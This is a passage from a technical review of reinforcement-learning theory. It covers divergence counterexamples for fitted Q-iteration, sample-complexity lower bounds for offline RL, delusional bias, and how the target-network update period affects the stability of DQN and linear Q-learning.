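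Kolomeytsev is more open about the same gap in his analysis of V-learning. He separates the algorithm used in practice, which has a replay buffer and interleaved gradient steps, from an idealised version that draws fresh independent samples. He then splits the one-step error into six parts, which come from fitting, reuse of transitions, construction of the target, replay, choice of action and exploration. He proves a complete guarantee for the idealised version, assuming exact scores for choosing actions. For the replay version, he proves only that the policy loss is small if all six parts are small.

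The argument for the target network is that, without a frozen copy, the variance of the targets depends on the weights being trained, so minimising the loss favours networks whose targets vary little, even if their values are wrong. Jamieson presents this as the double-sampling problem, in which removing the bias would require two independent next states for every recorded state and action. Recorded data almost never contain both.

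This is a good reason not to minimise that loss directly, but DQN without a target network does not do so. The 2013 version computed the target from the network being trained but held it constant when taking the gradient. The noise in the next state averages out of such a step, so the expected step depends only on the difference between the prediction and its Bellman update. The bias identified in the argument arises in algorithms that also adjust the weights to change the target.

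The argument also depends on randomness in the environment. If the state and action fully determine the reward and the next state, the variance is zero with or without a target network. The Atari emulator is deterministic, so any variance comes from information missing from the four input frames and from randomness that experimenters add. On this reasoning the target network should matter little in such games, yet it became standard in DQN because it made training more stable. The target network does change how often the targets move, but the analysis leaves out this effect because it assumes exact minimisation.

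## Counterexamples and lower bounds when an assumption fails

Fitted Q-iteration can diverge even with unlimited data, an exact minimiser in every round and good coverage of the states. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) proved this in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* with a two-state environment in which Bellman completeness fails.

### A two-state environment where exact regression diverges

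State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads back to itself, and the agent has no choices to make. Every reward is zero, so both states have value 0. The function class has one adjustable weight, w, and gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w. Setting w = 0 makes both values correct, so the class is realisable.

Both states lead to state 2, so in each round they share the target γ × 2w. If the data contain the two states equally often, the regression chooses the new weight that minimises

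(w_new − 2γw)² + (2w_new − 2γw)²

The derivative is zero when 5w_new = 6γw, which gives

w_new = 1.2γw

For γ above 5/6, the weight grows in every round unless it starts at 0. At γ = 0.99, it grows by a factor of 1.188 per round. Starting from w = 1, the estimate for state 2 passes 100, the value ceiling for Atari, in the 23rd round, and the estimate for state 1 passes it in the 27th. A frozen target network only slows this growth, as van Hasselt and colleagues note.

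The class forces the second value to be twice the first, but the two targets are equal. With w = 1, both targets are 1.98, and the best compromise is 1.19 for state 1 and 2.38 for state 2. The next round computes both targets from state 2, whose value the regression has just overestimated.

Poor coverage doesn't cause the divergence. After one step the agent is always in state 2, which makes up half of the data, so the concentrability φ is only √2. The mix of states still matters. If state 1 makes up a fraction p of the data, each round multiplies w by 2γ(2 − p)/(4 − 3p). At γ = 0.99 this factor is below 1 only if p is less than about 3.9%. An agent that starts in state 1 and plays for 100 steps visits state 1 once, so p is 1% in its own data and the estimates converge to 0. With that data, φ is 1.005 instead of 1.41, so the multiplier in the error bound hardly differs between the data set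 that leads to convergence and the one that leads to divergence.

With equal weights on the two states and positive w, the fitted value is 0.8γw below its target at state 1 and 0.4γw above it at state 2. The root-mean-square one-step error is therefore √0.4 γ|w|, or about 0.63γ|w|. This error and the total error both grow in proportion to |w|, so the error-propagation inequality still holds. The policy loss is zero because each state has only one action. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy add that in environments with several actions, the same procedure can produce poor policies even when the function class can represent the optimal values.

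Fan and colleagues' cap on network outputs would stop the divergence but would not correct the values. If w may not exceed 50, so that no estimate exceeds 100, w reaches 50 by the 23rd round and stays there, because without the cap every later regression would give a larger w. FQI then converges to values of 50 and 100 for two states whose true values are zero.

### Realisability is not completeness

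The Bellman update of (w, 2w) is (2γw, 2γw), which assigns both states the same value. The only function in the class that does this has w = 0. The class therefore contains Q* but not the Bellman update of any other member.

Adding a second parameter fixes this. Let a state's value be w times its feature (1 or 2) plus an intercept b. With two free parameters for two states, the class contains every pair of values, so each regression reproduces the Bellman update exactly. Starting from values of (1, 2), the first round gives (1.98, 1.98), and every later round shrinks both values by 1%. Van Hasselt and colleagues used gradient steps to train a similar model, with value w(feature + u) and a learnable u. The estimates first grew as if diverging, then converged to 0.

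Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding functions to a class can never harm realisability but can destroy completeness. In the two-state example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete. Adding all the functions (w, 2w) makes it incomplete, and adding an intercept makes it complete again. A larger network that can represent everything a smaller one can will be able to represent Q* at least as well, but its one-step errors may be worse because it has to represent the Bellman updates of more functions.

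For classes that divide the states into groups and give each group a single value per action, Chen and Jiang showed that completeness holds exactly when states in the same group have the same reward for every action and the same probabilities of moving to each group. Realisability requires only that they have the same optimal values. For example, two game screens might have the same optimal values even though one offers a small reward now and the other a larger one later. Grouping them doesn't stop the class from representing Q*, but it breaks completeness.

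Completeness also does not guarantee that the fitted functions converge. Chen and Jiang's guarantee for FQI covers the policy after many rounds, even if the functions keep oscillating. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) describes completeness as restrictive and unlikely to hold in practice, yet seemingly necessary.

### Lower bounds for every algorithm

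The two-state example shows that one algorithm fails, but it leaves open whether another could succeed with the same data and function class. An information-theoretic lower bound shows that none can, because the data don't contain enough information.

Chen and Jiang proved a lower bound for the case where coverage fails. Their environment is a tree with |A| branches at every node and a depth of about 1/(1−γ). Only the leaves give rewards, and each gives 1 with probability one half, except one leaf that does so slightly more often. At γ = 0.99 and with two actions, the tree has 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, or about 10³⁰, and the number of samples needed to find the best leaf is at least proportional to that. This holds even if the algorithm is given a small class that contains Q* and a second class that contains all the Bellman updates it needs, and can choose its own data. No data set covers such a tree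 well, so the concentrability is also exponential in the depth, and the lower bound does not contradict the upper bounds.

They also found environments where coverage is easier. If an agent sees complicated images that depend only on a small number of hidden situations, such as its position in a grid, some data distribution has a concentrability of at most the number of hidden situations times the number of actions. With 100 positions and four actions, the bound is 400, however many images there are.

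Chen and Jiang conjectured that realisability and concentrability are not enough without completeness, but could not prove it. They showed that two standard ways of proving it would fail.

In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assumed that the action values of every policy, not just the best one, are linear in d known features, and that the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. In ordinary regression, these two conditions are enough for sample-efficient estimation. But the paper proves that for a task of H steps, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error. With 10 features and 20 steps, that is about 10¹⁴ samples, even though the environment in the proof has only about d × H states and two actions.

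They attribute this to geometric error amplification, in which each step backwards through the task multiplies the errors of the step after it. The two-state example similarly amplifies an error in the estimates by a factor of 1.188 per round. In Wang and colleagues' construction, the amplified error is sampling noise, so least-squares estimates are correct on average but vary enormously between data sets. Their result did not settle the conjecture, because data can cover every feature direction and still miss important states, which makes feature coverage a weaker condition than concentrability.

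Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that realizability and concentrability together do not guarantee sample-efficient offline learning. The agent in their environment makes one choice that matters. At γ = 0.99, action 1 is worth about 37, and action 2 is worth either 24.5 or 49, depending on which of two families the environment belongs to. To choose correctly, the learner only has to identify the family. The function class contains just two functions, one for each family, and each gives the correct values of every policy in its family. The concentrability is at most 16.

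Action 2 leads to a random "planted" state, one of a large number of intermediate states. From there the agent moves with probability α to a state X, which gives reward 1 forever, and otherwise to a state Y, which gives no reward. No policy reaches the other, "unplanted" intermediate states, but they appear in the data. They lead to a state Z with probability β and otherwise to Y.

| | Share of planted states | α | β | Data transitions from intermediate states to X, Y and Z |
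| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First family | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Second family | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |

The overall proportions are identical, so the learner cannot infer α from them. It could get the answer from the reward at Z, but the data do not include Z and need not, because no policy reaches it. The learner therefore has to work out which states are planted, which requires seeing the same intermediate state more than once. This becomes rare as the number of states S grows. Foster and colleagues proved that any algorithm needs on the order of S^(1/3) samples. Since S can be arbitrarily large, no guarantee can depend only on coverage, the horizon and the size of the function class.

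Completeness fails here because the Bellman update can produce a function that depends on which states are planted. Applying the update of an environment in the first family to the value function of the second gives 24.75 at planted states and 74.25 at unplanted states. A complete class would therefore need a separate function for every possible set of planted states.

Foster and colleagues proved a second theorem, in which the data come from a mixture of real policies, as in a replay buffer.

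| Lower bound | Assumptions it keeps | Assumptions it drops | Samples needed, up to constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and Jiang | Realisability, completeness, free choice of data | Any limit on concentrability | \|A\|^(1/(1−γ)) |
| Wang and colleagues | Linear values for every policy, even coverage of the features | Completeness, concentrability | (d/2)^H |
| Foster and colleagues, arbitrary data | Realisability for every policy, concentrability of at most 16 | Completeness | S^(1/3) |
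| Foster and colleagues, data from policies | Realisability for every policy, concentrability of at most C | Completeness | The smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)) |

The last of these bounds is weak when coverage is good. At C = 64 the term 2^(C/32) is only 4, and it reaches 1,000 at about C = 320.

### How far the lower bounds apply to DQN

The bounds without completeness concern a fixed collection of separate transitions, but DQN collects its own data. In Foster and colleagues' environment, an agent that could interact with it would learn the answer by taking action 2 a few dozen times and counting how often it ended up in X.

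Recorded episodes would work just as well, because an episode that begins with action 2 shows where that action leads. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) proves more generally that a moderate number of samples is enough without completeness if the data consist of whole trajectories, concentrability holds, and the values of every policy are linear in the features. The paper also cites an earlier result that the number of samples needed is still exponential in the horizon if only the policy under evaluation has linear values. DQN stores whole trajectories in its buffer, but its one-step targets use each transition separately.

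Foster and colleagues' environment also relies on random transitions. They note that if transitions are deterministic, realisability and concentrability are enough for an algorithm, analysed by Chen and Jiang, that minimises the Bellman error directly. In the two-state example, this algorithm minimises (w − 2γw)² + (2w − 2γw)², which gives w = 0. So on the deterministic Atari emulator, an algorithm with good coverage could in principle do without completeness. This result doesn't apply to DQN, which holds its targets constant instead of minimising the Bellman error directly.

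Work since 2021 has mostly explored which other assumptions can replace completeness. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which shares its main title with the paper by Foster and colleagues, reviews several. One, due to Xie and Jiang, is a stronger form of coverage that requires the probability of each next state to be at most C times that state's share of the data. Under this assumption, realisability of Q* alone is enough. But in a deterministic game, each action leads to its next state with probability 1, so every reachable screen must make up at least 1/C of the data. C must therefore be at least the number of reachable screens, which is too large in Atari games for the guarantee to be useful.

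*The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from the lower bounds that little is possible with only realisability and coverage. This was still the case in November 2026, when *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) gave guarantees for correcting existing value estimates. Its guarantee for corrections based on observed returns does not involve completeness, but its guarantee for corrections based on bootstrapped targets contains the inherent Bellman error, the same error floor as in the bounds for FQI.

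### Why the multiplier of 19,800 cannot shrink

Even when all the assumptions hold, the error-propagation bound multiplies the one-step error by 2γ/(1−γ)², or 19,800 at γ = 0.99. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) shows that no proof can reduce this factor when errors are measured by their largest value over all states.

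The example has states numbered 1, 2, 3, …. In state 1 the agent stays there and receives no reward. In each state i > 1 it can move to state i − 1 for no reward, or stay and incur a penalty of 2ε(γ − γ^i)/(1−γ). Moving is optimal, so every state has optimal value 0. Value iteration starts from these values, but in round k it makes an error of −ε at state k and +ε at state k + 1.

These two errors move up the row one state per round, as fast as bootstrapping passes values along it, so each round's errors add to the earlier ones. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the estimate for state k eventually falls to about −1 and the estimate for state k + 1 rises to about +1. Moving down and staying then look equally good in state k + 1, so a greedy policy may stay there forever, incurring a penalty of nearly 1.98 at every step. The total loss approaches 198, the maximum the bound allows.

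This counterexample also works within Atari's reward limits. If ε is 1/198, or about 0.005, no penalty exceeds 1, and the loss approaches 100. The agent's value approaches the lowest possible, even though no regression error exceeds ε.

Most of the loss comes from repeating a single bad choice. Each greedy policy in the sequence chooses to stay in only one state, and that state differs from policy to policy. Scherrer and Lesner therefore let the agent use the latest policy for its first action, the previous policy for its second, and so on. In the example, the agent pays the penalty once and then moves down the row, so it loses 1.98 instead of 198. In general, this reduces the multiplier to 2γ/(1−γ), which is 198 at γ = 0.99. Scherrer (2012) had already obtained the same improvement for value iteration in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision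 Processes*. DQN could do something similar by keeping its old target networks, but it normally discards them and acts on the current network.

The example depends on small errors that are perfectly timed and always in the worst place. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy had proved a bound with the same (1−γ)² factor for a convergent method that groups states, and had given an example that attains it. They suspected that real applications would rarely come close to the worst case.

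### Delusional bias

The maximum in the Bellman update picks the best action separately for each next state. With a restricted function class, there may be no single set of weights whose greedy policy takes all of those actions. In that case, the targets contain values that no policy available to the learner can achieve. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier named this error delusional bias in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018).

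The example has four states in a row and no discounting. Action 2 moves the agent to the next state and gives a reward of 2 at the end of the row. Action 1 ends the episode, except that in state 1 it gives a reward of 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent to state 4 instead of ending. Taking action 2 in every state gives a return of 2. The function class has only two weights, and its features let a greedy policy choose action 2 in state 2 only if the first weight is positive, and in state 3 only if it is negative, so no greedy policy takes action 2 in both. The best greedy policy takes action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 4, for an expected return of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

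Q-learning does not find it. A negative first weight gives state 3 a high estimated value, which raises the target for state 2. Fitting that target pushes the weight up, which lowers state 3's estimated value and the target with it. With data from a policy that acts randomly half the time, the updates settle at a compromise where the agent takes action 1 in state 4 and earns 0.3.

The order of the data can make this worse. Lu and colleagues consider training on batches from state 4, then 3, then 2, then 1. After the first two batches, the weight is −2 and the estimated value of state 3 is 2, which is correct. The batch from state 2 then changes the weight to 2.5 and gives state 2 an estimated value of 2, and the batch from state 1 gives state 1 the same value. The agent now moves along the row with an estimated return of 2, but at state 3 the estimated value of action 2 is −2.5, so it takes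 action 1 and ends the episode with no reward.

Q* isn't realisable in this example, so the failure is consistent with the guarantees for FQI, whose bounds include an error floor. That floor doesn't distinguish this conflict between actions from any other lack of fit. Lu and colleagues argue that a larger network does not solve the problem, since any class of limited capacity has some combination of actions that it can't express. This is true, but such a combination may involve far more states than a small example does, or states that never matter in a game. Their argument shows that delusional bias is always possible in principle, but not whether it affects a network with 1.7 million weights.

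The bias can also make the estimates diverge, as in another example from the same work, where correcting for the bias restores convergence. The correction keeps several candidate values for each action, records which choices each value depends on, and discards any value whose choices conflict. Lu and colleagues proved that this finds the best policy in the class, provided the learner can check whether a given set of choices is possible.

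### Oscillation when the data follow the estimates

The theorem of Fan and colleagues assumes a fixed data distribution, whereas DQN's data change with its estimates. *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) shows how this can affect training in an environment with two states and two actions, using a linear version of DQN with a replay buffer, a target network, and a function class that contains Q* exactly. Three runs started from the same weights, at which the greedy policy was already optimal. One converged to Q*, one converged to a suboptimal policy, and one ended up switching back and forth between two suboptimal policies.

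To explain this, they divided the space of weights into regions, one for each greedy policy. Within a region the policy doesn't change, so the data distribution doesn't either, and the average update pulls the weights towards one fixed point. If that point is inside the region, training can end there, however bad the policy is. If it is outside, the weights move towards it until they cross into another region, where both the data distribution and the direction of the pull change.

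Sometimes the updates on both sides of a border point towards it. The weights then slide along the border and settle at a point where two actions have equal estimated values, and the greedy policy flips between them indefinitely. Gopalan and Thoppe compare this to a number that goes down by one step when it is positive and up by one step otherwise. If the steps keep shrinking, the number converges to 0 but its sign keeps changing. The estimates look stable, so a plot of the largest Q-value would not reveal the flipping. The DQN with two hidden units kept switching its policy in a similar way.

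In the other main example, training can end at only one point, and the greedy policy there is the worst of the four possible policies. Every run reaches that point, so more data or training time would not help.

The proof covers a simplified algorithm that samples from the current policy's long-run distribution, without a buffer or a target network. It also assumes shrinking step sizes and applies to a Q-learning run only if the weights stay bounded, which is not guaranteed. DQN's buffer makes its data distribution change more gradually than in the proof, but the three runs with a buffer and a target network show that this is not always enough.

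These results are compatible with the convergence theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which applies only to starting weights close to those that reproduce Q*. Gopalan and Thoppe's runs started with the optimal policy but different weights, and they still failed.

Function classes that store one value for each group of states are less prone to this problem. *API Survey*, a survey of approximate policy iteration (which alternates between estimating a policy's values and acting greedily on them), explains that evaluating policies by temporal-difference methods can make them oscillate, whereas grouping states does not, though it limits the range of value functions that can be represented. Gopalan and Thoppe also use their method to prove convergence to Q* when every state and action has a separate value.

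### From constructed examples to Atari

The two-state environment proves that realisability and coverage alone do not guarantee that FQI converges, for any network class that includes such a case. It does not show how often a game and a network combine in this way. Van Hasselt and colleagues call such examples typically contrived, and none of their Atari runs diverged without limit.

An example can still suggest what to measure. If DQN's estimates spike for the same reason as in the two-state environment, the one-step error should grow in proportion to the estimates, and the network should overestimate values at the states that supply the next targets. Either letting the network represent the missing function or drawing the data from the current policy should stop the growth.

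The kind of oscillation Gopalan and Thoppe describe should stop, or at least change, when the data no longer depend on the policy. Policy churn on Atari persisted when Schaul and colleagues fixed the data distribution, so the sliding mechanism can't be its main source. The mechanism could still contribute to slower changes that measuring single updates would not reveal, such as a policy that gets worse over millions of frames.

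## Analyses of how often the target network is updated

The target period places DQN between one-step Q-learning, which has a period of one, and neural FQI, which finishes each regression before updating the targets.

The bounds for neural FQI imply a maximum target-update period, although the period does not appear in them. At γ = 0.99, the bound of Fan and colleagues is informative only after 527 rounds. An Atari run of 200 million frames with one gradient step every 16 frames has 12.5 million steps. For the bound to become informative during that run, the period could be at most about 23,700 steps. The bound sets no minimum period because it assumes exact minimisation, which removes any harm a short period would do.

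### The two-state example with a frozen target

In the two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, the estimates are w and 2w, all true values are zero, and exact regression multiplies w by 1.188 in every round at γ = 0.99. DQN would take gradient steps towards the regression's answer instead of jumping to it. Let w̄ be the frozen copy that supplies the targets. One step of size α on half the mean squared error gives

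w_new = w − α(2.5w − 2.97w̄)

where 2.5 is the mean squared feature, (1² + 2²)/2, and 2.97 is γ times the mean product of each state's feature with the next state's, (1 × 2 + 2 × 2)/2. With α = 0.1, every step closes a quarter of the gap between w and the regression's answer, 1.188w̄. Since w equals w̄ at the start of each period, t steps followed by a copy multiply it by

1.188 − 0.188 × 0.75^t

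*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* derives the same formula for any linear Q-function, with matrices in place of the numbers.

At t = 1 the factor is 1.047, so w grows by 4.7% per step. At t = 100 it is 1.188 per copy, or about 0.17% per step. At t = 625, the period in van Hasselt and colleagues' Atari runs, w grows by 0.028% per step. Starting from w = 1, the target network's estimate for state 2 passes the value ceiling of 100 after 86 steps at t = 1 and after 14,375 steps at t = 625, which is 23 copies or 230,000 frames of play. A longer period slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it, because the factor is above 1 for every t.

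If the example is given an intercept b, the estimates become w + b and 2w + b, and exact regression converges. One-step Q-learning on the same function class still diverges, whatever the step size. Suppose the values start at 1 and 2. The target for state 1 is then 1.98, far above its estimate, while state 2 is almost on target. A gradient step with α = 0.1 increases w and b to raise the value of state 1, but it raises the value of state 2 by more because state 2 has the larger feature. The values become 1.095 and 2.142, which leaves state 1 further from its new target than it was from the old one. After many such steps, the estimates grow by about 4.5% per step.

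Freezing the target gives the network time to fit state 1 before the target changes, which is what people usually hope a target network will do. With α = 0.1, training diverges when the target is updated every 20 steps or fewer and converges when it is updated every 21 steps or more.

A long period can also cause divergence. Let the estimates be w and −2w, and let state 1 make up 95% of the data. The weight w = 0 is still correct. The target for state 1 is now −1.98w, and exact regression multiplies w by −1.46, so w changes sign and grows each round. A single gradient step per round multiplies w by 0.72. A period of 4 steps is close to ideal, as it leaves about 5% of w. The factor is −0.96 at 13 steps, where w still shrinks, and −1.02 at 14, where it diverges.

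| Estimates for states 1 and 2 | Share of state 1 in the data | Periods that converge at α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w and 2w | 50% | None |
| w + b and 2w + b | 50% | 21 steps or more |
| w and −2w | 95% | 13 steps or fewer |
| w and 2w | 1% | All |

### Conditions for convergence with linear features

In *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025) explain why a longer period between target updates can help or hurt. They study the evaluation of a fixed policy, which needs no maximum over actions. Of their three algorithms, temporal-difference (TD) learning takes one gradient step per target, partially fitted Q-iteration takes a fixed number, and FQI completes the regression.

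TD learning, FQI and partially fitted iteration all iterate on the same system of linear equations, but with different preconditioners, the matrices that scale and rotate each correction. TD learning's preconditioner is the step size, which is the same in every direction. FQI's is the inverse of the feature covariance matrix, which makes corrections larger in directions where the features vary little. As the period between target updates grows, the preconditioner of partially fitted iteration changes from TD learning's to FQI's. In the two-state example with one weight, the preconditioner is 0.1 for one step, 0.4(1 − 0.75^t) for t steps and 0.4 for the full regression.

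Since the equations are the same, the target period affects whether and how fast a run converges but not the solution it converges to, provided that the solution is unique. Wu and colleagues prove that convergence of one method does not imply convergence of another. They reject the common view of FQI as TD learning with more updates, which might suggest that FQI converges whenever TD learning does. The version of the example with an intercept converges under FQI and diverges under TD learning, and the version with opposite signs does the reverse.

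They also offer a reason why FQI has a better reputation in practice. A mild condition guarantees that FQI has exactly one fixed point, even if some features are redundant. In the two-state example with one weight, the condition fails only at γ = 5/6, where the regression returns whatever w it is given. With redundant features, however, more updates per target can make partially fitted iteration diverge unless the learning rate is lowered. Wu and colleagues warn that this may affect DQN when its features are poor.

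The maximum in Q-learning complicates the analysis because the greedy policy changes with the weights, and each greedy policy multiplies the error by its own matrix. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* handles this with the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth per round that any sequence of these matrices can produce. If it is below 1, the error shrinks to zero for any sequence of greedy policies.

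The main result for periodic copies has two conditions:

- The step size must be below 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix. This makes the gradient steps converge while the target is frozen. In the one-weight example, the limit is 0.8.
- The joint spectral radius for projected Q-value iteration, which is FQI with linear features and unlimited data, must be below 1.

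Every sufficiently long period then converges, and the weights reach the solution of the projected Bellman equation, so the only remaining error comes from the limits of the features. If one-step Q-learning has a joint spectral radius below 1 instead, a period of one converges. Neither result extends to intermediate periods, which can fail the test when a period of one and long periods both pass it, or pass it when both fail.

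The theorem does not specify how long is long enough, and the second condition is impractical to check for a large problem. The set contains one matrix for every deterministic policy, which is 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, matrices for 100 states and four actions. A radius above 1 also proves little about any single run, since the run may never go through the sequence of policies that makes the error grow. The analysis assumes a fixed data distribution that covers every state and action, so it excludes the oscillations that Gopalan and Thoppe found when the data distribution depends on the estimates.

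Many later algorithms replace periodic copies with soft updates, which move the target weights a fraction β of the way towards the current weights at every step. A small β acts like a long period between copies. If projected Q-value iteration passes the test above, soft updates converge for every sufficiently small positive β. If the target moves after the gradient step, β = 1 is the same as one-step Q-learning, so it is stable whenever one-step Q-learning is. If the target moves before the gradient step, it lags by one step even at β = 1, so the stability of one-step Q-learning does not guarantee stability in this case. The two-state example with one weight and even data still diverges for every positive β.

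*Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) replaces the fixed update period with a continuous parameter λ, here a number between 0 and 1. The method averages the results of all possible periods, giving period m the weight (1−λ)λ^(m−1). The average period is 1/(1−λ), so λ = 0.9984 corresponds to 625 steps. The method inherits the stability of one-step Q-learning when λ is small and that of projected Q-value iteration when λ is close to 1. Averaging does not help when every period diverges, as in the one-weight example, where every factor in the average is above 1.

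### Guarantees that change the algorithm

Other results obtain stability by adding more than a target network to Q-learning. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) adds ridge regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the weights, and two projections in a soft target update, each of which moves the weights to the nearest point of an allowed region. With linear features, these additions make several otherwise divergent algorithms converge, including Q-learning with a behaviour policy that changes during training. The paper's conference slides also show linear Q-learning diverging on Baird's counterexample, a small environment built to produce off-policy divergence, and converging once it has a target network.

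The penalty changes the answer, because the weights converge to the solution of a regularised problem. The two-state example shows how much this can matter. Suppose state 1 gives a reward of −0.98 and state 2 a reward of 0.02. The true values are then exactly 1 and 2, so w = 1 is perfect. If the regression adds a penalty ηw² to the mean squared error, each round gives

w_new = (2.97w − 0.47)/(2.5 + η)

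which converges only if η is above 0.47. The limit is −0.47/(η − 0.47). With η = 1 the estimates settle at about −0.89 and −1.77, and a larger penalty moves them towards zero. Every penalty strong enough to stop the divergence leaves the estimates with the wrong sign. This is an extreme case, but it shows that convergence and accuracy are separate achievements.

*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* describes three further results. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2023) combine a target network with truncation, which cuts off estimates at a fixed limit, and prove a finite-sample guarantee for linear Q-learning, up to the error that the features cause. That error can be large. In the two-state example with zero rewards and target estimates cut off at 100, a run that starts from a positive w settles at 59.4 for state 1 and 118.8 for state 2. The estimate for state 2 exceeds the limit,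 although no target does, because the regression overshoots there.

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) cover non-linear function approximation, so their setting is the closest to DQN's. They treat TD learning with a target network as partially fitted policy evaluation. According to Wu and colleagues, they show that more updates per target can stabilise this method under conditions that already make FQI converge. The result therefore extends FQI's stability to a method with a target network, but it requires regularity and conditioning assumptions on the function class that a deep network may not satisfy.

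Che and colleagues (2024) show that a target network stabilises off-policy bootstrapping when linear features are over-parameterised, meaning that there are more weights than the data need. Their result mainly concerns estimating the values of a given policy. The intercept version of the two-state example fits this result, since the extra weight brings convergence only when the target period is long enough. Wu and colleagues note that Che and colleagues' proof makes many assumptions about the features, the transitions and the sampling distribution.

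| Result | What it adds to DQN or assumes about it | What it guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | Linear features, a fixed policy to evaluate | Exact conditions for convergence at each period |
| *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* | Linear features, fixed data with full coverage, the two stability conditions | Convergence to the projected solution for long enough periods |
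| Zhang, Yao and Whiteson | Linear features, two projections, ridge regularisation | Convergence to a regularised solution |
| Chen, Clarke and Maguluri | Linear features, truncation | A finite-sample bound, up to the features' error |
| Fellows and colleagues | Regularity and conditioning assumptions, TD methods | Stability with enough updates per target |
| Che and colleagues | Over-parameterised linear features, assumptions on data and transitions | Stability, with a bound on estimation error that holds with high probability |
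| Weissmann and colleagues | A separate stored value for every state and action | A finite-sample bound that contains the period |

None of these results covers Q-learning with an ordinary deep network, a replay buffer that the agent fills as it learns, and a maximum over actions.

### Noise and the period in tabular Q-learning

If every state-action pair has its own value, the regression can match any target, and the amplification in the two-state example cannot happen. If the updates are also noiseless and cover every pair at each step, *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* shows that a period of m steps between copies multiplies the worst-case error by γ + (1−γ)(1−α)^m per copy. A long period only slows learning in this setting. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, halving the error takes 693 steps with a period of 1 and 6,900 steps with a period of 100.

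Random rewards and transitions change this. Weissmann and colleagues analyse this case with an outer loop over copies and an inner loop of K stochastic gradient steps. Let E be the largest error in the table when a period begins, and let η be the expected largest error with which the K steps approximate the exact Bellman update. Because the Bellman operator is a contraction,

expected error after the copy ≤ γE + η

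This inequality holds for any optimiser. To bound η, Weissmann and colleagues assume that every step samples each state-action pair with at least some probability ξ, and that the variance of the rewards is bounded. Their step size starts at 1 in each period and then falls roughly in proportion to 1/k. They prove that

η ≤ (√c₁ E + √c₂)/√K

where the constants c₁ and c₂ grow as ξ shrinks. The part with c₁ fades along with the error, but the part with c₂ does not, so the bound for a fixed period levels off at a floor proportional to 1/√K. Halving the floor takes a period four times as long. While E is large, in contrast, even a rough Bellman update reduces it, and long periods waste samples.

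Weissmann and colleagues therefore lengthen the period by a factor of γ^(−2/3) at every copy. At γ = 0.99 this is 0.67% per copy. Applied to DQN with a starting period of 625 steps, the schedule would copy the target network about 730 times in 12.5 million steps instead of 20,000 times, and the last period would be about 85,000 steps long. To bring the expected error below ε, the number of samples needed is, for γ near 1, of order

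best fixed period: log(1/((1−γ)ε)) / (ξ²(1−γ)⁵ε²)
increasing period: 1 / (ξ²(1−γ)⁵ε²)

The increasing schedule removes the logarithm, which is about 7 at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. This improvement is modest next to the factor 1/(1−γ)⁵, which is 10¹⁰. With uniform sampling, both formulas grow with the square of the number of state-action pairs, whereas the formula in an earlier analysis by Lee and He grows with the cube.

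The experiments tested the theory on a 4 × 4 grid with 52 state-action pairs. The agent has to reach a goal worth 1 on average while avoiding bombs worth −3. In part of the grid, rewards are either −2.1 or 2.0 with equal probability. That region is slightly worse than the normal squares on average, but a few lucky samples can make it look better than it is. The experiments sampled all pairs uniformly, as the theory allows.

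| Discount factor | Period 1,000 | Period 10,000 | Period 100,000 | Increasing period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 0.9 | Stops at a large error | Stops at a large error | Reaches an error around 0.1 | Lowest final errors |
| γ = 0.95 | Large error throughout | Stops at a large error | Small error and high score | Small error if the first period is 10,000 or more |

Noise could explain the plateaus. In a period of 1,000 steps, each state-action pair gets about 19 samples, and the average of 19 rewards from the noisy region has a standard error of about 0.47. With a period of 100,000 steps, the standard error is about 0.05. Bootstrapping accumulates these errors over rounds and can multiply them by up to 10 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.95, which is consistent with the need for longer periods at the higher discount factor. Ordinary Q-learning with a period of one and a constant step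 size also failed on the grid, which Weissmann and colleagues attribute to strong overestimation early in training.

The constants in the bound are far too pessimistic to set the period. For this grid at γ = 0.9, c₁ is about 55,000, and the bound guarantees progress only if γ + √(c₁/K) < 1, which requires K > 5.5 million. In the experiment, a period of 100,000 was enough. The bound predicts the direction of the effect and the shape of the trade-off, which is more than the bounds for neural FQI do, but practitioners would still have to find the period by trial.

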